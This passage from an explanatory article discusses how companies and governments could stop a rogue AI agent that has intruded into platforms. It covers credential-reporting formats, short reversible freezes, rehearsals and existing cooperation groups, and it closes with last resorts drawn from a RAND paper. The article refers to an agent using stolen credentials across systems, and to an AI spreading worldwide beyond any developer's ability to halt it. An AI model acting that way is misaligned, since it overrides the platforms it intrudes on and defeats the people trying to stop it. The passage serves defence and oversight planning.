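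If California wins, the court could make OpenAI change how it tests and monitors its models, which might prevent or shorten another intrusion. The suit names no platform as a defendant, so it wouldn't create a procedure for removing an agent from other companies' systems.

### What a faster joint response would need

Companies could agree on much of that procedure without waiting for a new law. They would first need named contacts who can act at any hour. A general support address is a poor substitute, but in July OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer.

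They would also need a shared format for reporting credentials. Emailing a list of stolen keys creates another copy for someone to steal. For long random keys, the sender could instead provide a hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. The issuer could compare it with the fingerprints of keys it has issued, provided both sides calculate them the same way. For a self-contained token, the sender could give its serial number, if it has one. A useful report would also list when the agent used the credential and anything the agent created with it. The issuer would reply with the time its services stopped accepting the credential.

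The hardest point to agree on is who may stop an agent before anyone knows whose it is. Nineteenth-century railways faced a similar problem when a train broke down out of sight of the next one. Perez describes how British railways gave guards, drivers, gatekeepers and others small explosive charges to place on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop without first finding out who had placed it or why. He could then move forward cautiously, but had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

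A platform could apply the same principle with a short, reversible freeze. After a credible report from a known contact, it would suspend the credential or job for a few hours and preserve the evidence. The freeze would then end unless someone confirmed the danger. Companies would need to agree in advance who pays if a freeze interrupts legitimate business, because a platform that fears being sued will tend to wait. They might also agree that the platform will warn a hospital or power company before freezing anything.

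Rehearsals would show whether these arrangements work. A developer could place harmless test credentials with five platforms, report them at three in the morning, and measure how long each platform takes to disable them. A stop mechanism does little good if people don't think to use it. In February 2026, riders at a Boston-area station walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign made the difference, but testing people's readiness is inexpensive.

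Existing groups already provide some of these pieces:

| Need | Existing arrangement | What it lacks for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | FIRST, an international association of security response teams | Many small platforms have no such team |
| Shared format | GitHub's secret-scanning partnerships, which send leaked keys to the companies that issued them | A way to report keys that a developer finds in an agent's transcript |
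| Early action | The group that blocked Conficker's domain names before its operators could use them | Cover for accounts, tokens and jobs as well as domain names |
| Rehearsals | AI incident exercises that CISA ran with companies and foreign governments in 2024 | Regular tests of whether credentials really stop working |

The AI companies also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It would be a natural place to compile the developers' contacts. Its members include several large cloud companies, but a joint response would also need code hosts, email providers and registrars. The Conficker group is the most encouraging precedent because competitors and registries in many countries worked together every day, although they had the advantage of knowing which domain names to block.

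Most of these arrangements, like the accord, depend on voluntary cooperation. A platform that ignores its contacts would still face a customer's complaint, a court or a regulator.

### Last resorts

If an agent runs on many servers in countries that won't help, and no developer can halt it, a government could begin by ordering cloud companies to disconnect particular machines and ordering internet providers to block their addresses. These measures could cut off innocent customers, but they are reversible and leave most of the internet working. Korea already has a law on emergency shutdowns of what it calls intelligent information services.

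*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, assesses three more extreme measures. They are meant for an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, a far worse situation than any of the known cases. The paper finds that none of the three is a dependable solution.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The blasts would cause little direct damage on the ground, but the electromagnetic pulses could destroy electronics and power grids. Each explosion affects only part of the planet, so reaching everywhere the AI might be running would take many, and shielded computers could survive. The people below would lose electricity, and with it much of their water supply, medical care and food distribution. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions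 for an attack.

Shutting down the global internet would do less physical damage and could stop copies of the AI from communicating or spreading. But the internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks, and no authority can switch them all off. A shutdown would interrupt payments, hospitals and emergency services, and cut off the responders' own communications and revocation messages. A copy on a server with its own power would keep running, and so would any scheduled job that needed only that machine.

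The third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue AI. Some would spread widely and use up the computing power it needs, while others would look for its copies and destroy them. This could be more selective than the other two options, but the defenders would be putting software on millions of computers without their owners' permission, and would need to be sure they could stop it afterwards.
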